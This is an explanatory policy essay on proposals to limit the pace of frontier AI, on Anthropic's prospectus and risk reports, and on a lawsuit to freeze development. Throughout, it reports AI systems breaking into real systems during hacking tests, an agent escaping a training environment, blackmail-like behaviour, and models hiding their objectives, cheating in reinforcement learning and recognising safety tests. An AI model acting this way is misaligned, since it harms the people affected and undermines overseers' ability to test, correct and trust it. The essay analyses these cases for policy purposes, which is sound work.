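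On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), although they gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI scores its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 percent to about 47 percent.

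Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds in California's and Europe's laws because it also captures progress from using computing more efficiently. A METR staff member, speaking personally, made this point, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, also called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

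A limit based on perplexity has two serious weaknesses. First, perplexity measures only pre-training, and models now get much of their ability afterward. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made the same objection on December 4, using two other OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Second, a limit on pre-training alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path." The warning is plausible, since models have learned to cheat for better scores during reinforcement learning.

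The other weakness is that each company tests its models on its own private code, so scores can't be compared between companies. A company with tidy, repetitive code will get a better score than one with messy code, even if their models are equally good. Models also divide text into tokens differently. A model with short tokens makes more predictions per page, but each is easier, which makes its score look better than it should. An independent body could fix much of this by scoring every model per character on the same set of documents. It would have to keep the documents secret for years, because a company that trained on them would get an excellent score without having a better model.

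The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. A regulator could therefore know a model's exact score without knowing what the model could do or whether it had become dangerous.

Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI would tie its first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. That limit might take effect soon, since Pachocki admitted in September that the company could rely less and less on models' written reasoning. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a bit harsh, because a limit that moves only when a company proves something is still a limit, and regulators approve new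 drugs in much the same way. But drug companies have to convince an agency that can refuse approval, and OpenAI's statement doesn't name one.

Other executives were less specific. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right." Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation." These statements are evidence that the concern has spread beyond two companies. But nobody can comply with or break a principle of human control until someone decides how to test for control and who does the testing.

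| Proposal | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What is still to be settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September) | Being a frontier company | Each company for itself, unless governments require it | What evaluators can do if a company ignores them |
| Coordinated limits (Amodei, September) | An agreement between companies or countries | Governments | How fast is too fast, and how to verify compliance |
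| White House accord (September) | Training and deploying frontier models | The companies, their auditors and their boards | Any penalty |
| Waiting period (Amodei, November) | Finishing a much stronger model | The government, under a new law | The exact length, and what counts as much stronger |
| Limits relative to people (OpenAI, November) | Reaching a capability threshold | Nobody named | The first limit, the inspector and the penalty |

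### What the companies have done on their own

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of its plan, and embedded evaluators had started work there by November. Embedding evaluators is the most valuable of its voluntary measures because it lets outsiders contradict the company and the other measures are hard to verify without it.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also adopted its own experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier," Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. He can fairly reply that a company waiting alone gives up ground to competitors that don't wait. The 14-day wait is also a clear improvement on February, when Anthropic let its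 staff use an early version of Mythos Preview after 24 hours of checks.

Two weeks may still be too short to find important problems. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack about seven weeks after its staff saw the first warning signs, and Anthropic took about three months to find the first of its own break-ins. A longer wait would not have helped either company unless somebody was looking for problems.

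Anthropic's biggest sacrifice was to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

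That sounds right, but outsiders cannot see the original schedule, and a company can move its chips to other useful work. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, researchers made up for most of the drop by training other models. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of its news, Parekh wrote, citing Reuters. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests investors thought either that the delay would cost the company little or that caution was good for business.

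OpenAI has made sacrifices too. Altman and Brockman wrote that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost." Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions," though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

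These actions are better evidence of sincerity than the essays are, but they do not settle whether the companies' overall strategy is wise. Amodei believes in a "race to the top," in which a leading company adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is a bad tradeoff if the best practices are still woefully inadequate, since competitors then copy the speed along with the practices. The tradeoff looks better if laws can slow everyone down, which may be one reason Amodei now wants such laws.

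### Who would gain from the rules?

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November essay obvious regulatory capture. He argued that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, "especially when their product is a single model family."

The arithmetic supports his argument. If compliance costs every company $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. If each model also needs its own $1 million assessment, a company with one large model can spread that cost over millions of customers, while a company that adapts 50 small models for 50 business clients must pay $50 million. Sacks warned that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use.

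Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a different objection in September. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. It had just had two consecutive profitable quarters, was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A general slowdown would suit such a company. Karpf's main question, whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, applies even if Amodei is sincere.

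The serious danger in these objections, taken together, is that legislators could end up with rules that fit only the companies that helped write them, even if nobody wrote the rules in bad faith. The largest companies know the most about frontier models, so they would supply the tests, the thresholds and much of the vocabulary of any law. OpenAI has already proposed a yardstick that it has used privately since at least 2019.

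Whether regulation would burden smaller companies, as Sacks fears, depends first on whom the law covers. Amodei has proposed rules for frontier companies, which would not include a business that adapts a small model to sort insurance claims. California's SB 53 already applies most of its requirements only to developers with large revenues. If Congress did the same, most of the companies Sacks is worried about would pay nothing. His argument is much stronger for a startup that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue. Exempting that startup would save it money but would be risky, because low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous. The government could instead pay for the evaluators and auditors, which would remove much of the fixed cost while ensuring the model is still tested.

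Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their guardrails.

The design of the waiting period matters just as much. Suppose company A finishes a powerful model on January 1 and company B reaches the same level on April 1. If both have to wait 90 days, A can deploy its model in April and B in July, so A keeps its three-month lead. If only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, B can also deploy in April, and A loses its lead. Anthropic's own voluntary rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law with the same wording would burden the leading company more than its competitors, while a law that made every company wait would protect the leader's position.

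Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling," leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that following the law should not shield a company that fails to take reasonable care. He had also publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. A firm trying to capture its regulator would usually want a federal law that replaced stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits as long as it complied. Amodei's positions are hard to explain if his purpose is to protect Anthropic from regulation.

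Other requests fit the company's interests better. Amodei supports export controls and, according to Mowshowitz, three bills meant to restrain China's AI development. These measures may be good for national security, but they would also hold back the Chinese companies whose open-weight models compete with Claude.

AI companies have mostly lobbied for lighter rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic asked California to soften it before giving it cautious support. This record is consistent with the best-known research on regulatory capture in AI, for which Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024. The experts were mainly worried that capture would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen of them thought companies gained influence by setting the agenda. The sample was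 small, and the interviews took place before any company head was asking for limits on the pace of AI development. But if the experts were right about capture, a voluntary accord that leaves companies to police themselves is a clearer example of it than a law that lets the government stop them from training a model.

A company's motive for wanting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. A law requiring smoke alarms makes money for the firms that sell them, but the alarms still warn people of fires. Motive matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small, and for details where a few words are worth a great deal of money. Karpf's objection is strongest on those details. Congress could adopt Amodei's proposed waiting period and OpenAI's proposed measure of progress, but people with no stake in either company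 should decide how long the wait lasts, which models it covers and who measures the progress.

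## Warnings in company filings and in court

In October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. The risk factors section, which describes what could go wrong, included a threat to humanity. Investors can sue over a missing risk, so Anthropic had less freedom to leave risks out of the prospectus than Dario Amodei had in his essays. In November, four nonprofits quoted an amended version of the filing in a lawsuit meant to stop five companies from developing more advanced AI.

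### What Anthropic told investors

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Many of the risks are ordinary, such as losing a large customer or facing local opposition to data centers.

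The warnings about misuse are fairly definite. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its most capable models had already shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. The company also acknowledged that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had got around them.

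Anthropic warned of a loss of control in which AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." It disclosed that models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail. It also described four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests, one more than it had announced in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search had missed the fourth case, which dated from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

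Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result."

It also warned that a catastrophe could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Many victims might then never receive compensation, which weakens the argument that the threat of lawsuits will make developers careful enough.

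### Why lawyers list so many risks

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering and lose money can sue if the company's filing misstated a material fact or omitted one that it had to include. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it. The expected loss to shareholders is $10 billion, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason to disclose the risk.

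Listing a risk that never materializes does a company little harm, so lawyers list almost everything. The length of Anthropic's risk factors is therefore weak evidence of danger. Its statements about past events are better evidence, because courts have found filings misleading when companies described something as only a possibility after it had already happened. Those rulings gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose the break-ins.

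Liability does much less to make companies candid about the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. The website The State of AI pointed out before the filing that securities law assumes the worst outcome for an investor is financial.

Anthropic was more guarded about extinction in its prospectus than Amodei has been elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan. The key sentence in the prospectus begins "Concerns have been raised" and leaves unclear whether the company shares them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot."

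The prospectus reveals more about Anthropic's incentives. As Mowshowitz reads it, the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Five weeks later, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company can believe without contradiction that it needs something to compete and that the law should slow everyone down. But a senator who read only the essay would not learn how much Anthropic's business depends on recursive self-improvement.

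In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company told non-investors little about the risks they face, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

### How a risk can be both low and unknown

Anthropic's technical risk reports are the closest thing to a prospectus written for the public. The company publishes them under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it calls a "voluntary framework," and uses them to argue for its rating of each danger.

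Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misalignment have gradually become less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of a resulting catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible." In August 2026, the company raised its rating to low. In a safety report on its next model, Anthropic explained that the change reflected "increased uncertainty" after the break-ins. The higher rating therefore did not necessarily mean that the models had become worse.

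Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, treats the misalignment that the company knows about separately from misalignment it may have missed. It gives four reasons for thinking that its models have no severe, widespread misalignment that it has failed to notice:

1. Its earlier models had not turned out that way.
2. Experiments with deliberately bad training suggest that such misalignment is hard to produce unnoticed.
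3. The training it actually used probably did not produce it.
4. Its alignment tests did not find it.

Anthropic judged that each of these reasons made hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely," and that together they made it "very unlikely." This is reasonable if the reasons are fairly independent. But a model that could hide its aims from the tests might also have misled the company about its earlier models, so the first and fourth reasons could fail together. The report lists related limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

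Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, again combined a low risk rating with an important unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Mythos 5.2 more aware of its situation than other recent Claude models. Such a model is more likely to notice that it is being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this affects its confidence in the model's safety.

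A good test result could therefore mean that the model behaves well, that it is good at spotting tests, or both. cheema notes that in 43 percent of records from one set of tests, Anthropic found signs inside the model that its awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

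Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognize the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerously misaligned, and every safe model passes. If the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models, 5 of them pass along with the 950 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous. If most of the dangerous models recognize the test and it catches only 10 percent of them, 45 pass, and the chance is about 4.5 percent. The developer sees the same passing result in both cases and might reasonably call either chance low. But the second is about nine times the first, and a regulator deciding whether the model should run a power grid would want to know which is right.

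Because Anthropic publishes its reasoning along with its ratings, outsiders have been able to check parts of its case. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft of its published summary, which Anthropic could then edit with METR's approval. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepted the low rating for misalignment but disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

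### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, in San Francisco Superior Court (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

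The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under this law, but they can ask for a court order to stop the practices.

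Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes leaders of all five companies. After listing their warnings, the plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements as hearsay, but California lets plaintiffs use a party's own statements against that party.

The quotations vary in value as evidence. The oldest are Elon Musk's 2014 comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. Neither man had yet founded an AI company, and Altman's remark sounds like at least half a joke. The insurance passage in Anthropic's prospectus is much stronger evidence because the company's lawyers reviewed it and the company filed it that same week. The incidents,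 such as a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, are the strongest evidence because they do not depend on anyone's forecast.

Even a sincere and accurate warning proves only part of the case.

| Question | What the plaintiffs have to show | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Can these groups sue? | That the companies' conduct cost them money or property, which can include staff time they diverted to counter it | The groups would have campaigned on AI anyway |
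| Is the conduct unlawful? | That it breaks some other law | No statute forbids training a powerful model, and hacking laws generally apply to people who act knowingly |
| If not, is it unfair? | Under one common test, that the harm outweighs the benefits | The benefits are large and the worst harms are speculative |
| Would an order help? | That the harm is likely to continue and a judge can prevent it | Developers elsewhere would carry on |

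The leaders' warnings help the plaintiffs most in arguing unfairness, because the warnings concern how much harm AI could do. The warnings help much less in showing that a company broke a law. Anthropic could also quote its own risk reports, which rate the danger as low, and the plaintiffs could quote the limitations listed in those reports.

The companies may also argue that California has already decided how to regulate them, because SB 53 requires risk assessments but does not forbid releasing a risky model. Courts will not use the Unfair Competition Law to prohibit what the legislature has clearly permitted. The plaintiffs can reply that failing to forbid something is different from permitting it, a distinction the California Supreme Court has recognized.

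The plaintiffs' biggest obstacle is probably the freeze they want the court to order. A judge would have to decide which models count as advanced, what research could continue and when the freeze would end. California courts can decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and this looks like one. A narrower order, such as one requiring better containment of hacking tests, would be easier to justify. As of November 13, the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

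### When candor becomes evidence

In September, plaintiffs also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Executives' proposals that everyone slow down may help these plaintiffs, while their warnings that AI is dangerous may help plaintiffs with the opposite complaint.

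Legal risk makes a warning more credible, because the company has something to lose by giving it, but it probably also makes warnings rarer. Companies are most likely to cut what they disclose voluntarily. Anthropic still has to tell investors about material risks, but it could publish shorter risk reports with fewer admissions. In its August report, for example, it revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. A cautious lawyer might have advised against such admissions, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

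Staying silent also carries a legal risk, because a jury may punish a company more severely if it hid a danger that later killed someone. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong, but it does not stop plaintiffs in another case from quoting an accurate warning.

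Other dangerous industries have gone further in protecting safety reports. In the United States, pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals share analyses of their mistakes with safety organizations without having to give them to plaintiffs, but patients can still obtain their medical records.

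A similar law for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a published risk report as proof of fault, while still letting them demand the underlying test results and logs. Regulators could still use the report. If one of those contractors had used Claude to make a weapon, the victims could have learned about the missing filters from the report and then proved the failure from the company's records.

With this protection, the victims would lose the clearest evidence that Anthropic knew about the problem, and they would have to pay experts to reconstruct it from technical records. A company might also put its worst facts into protected reports, hoping to keep them out of court. Lawmakers could limit these problems by withdrawing protection from a company that knew about a serious danger and did nothing.
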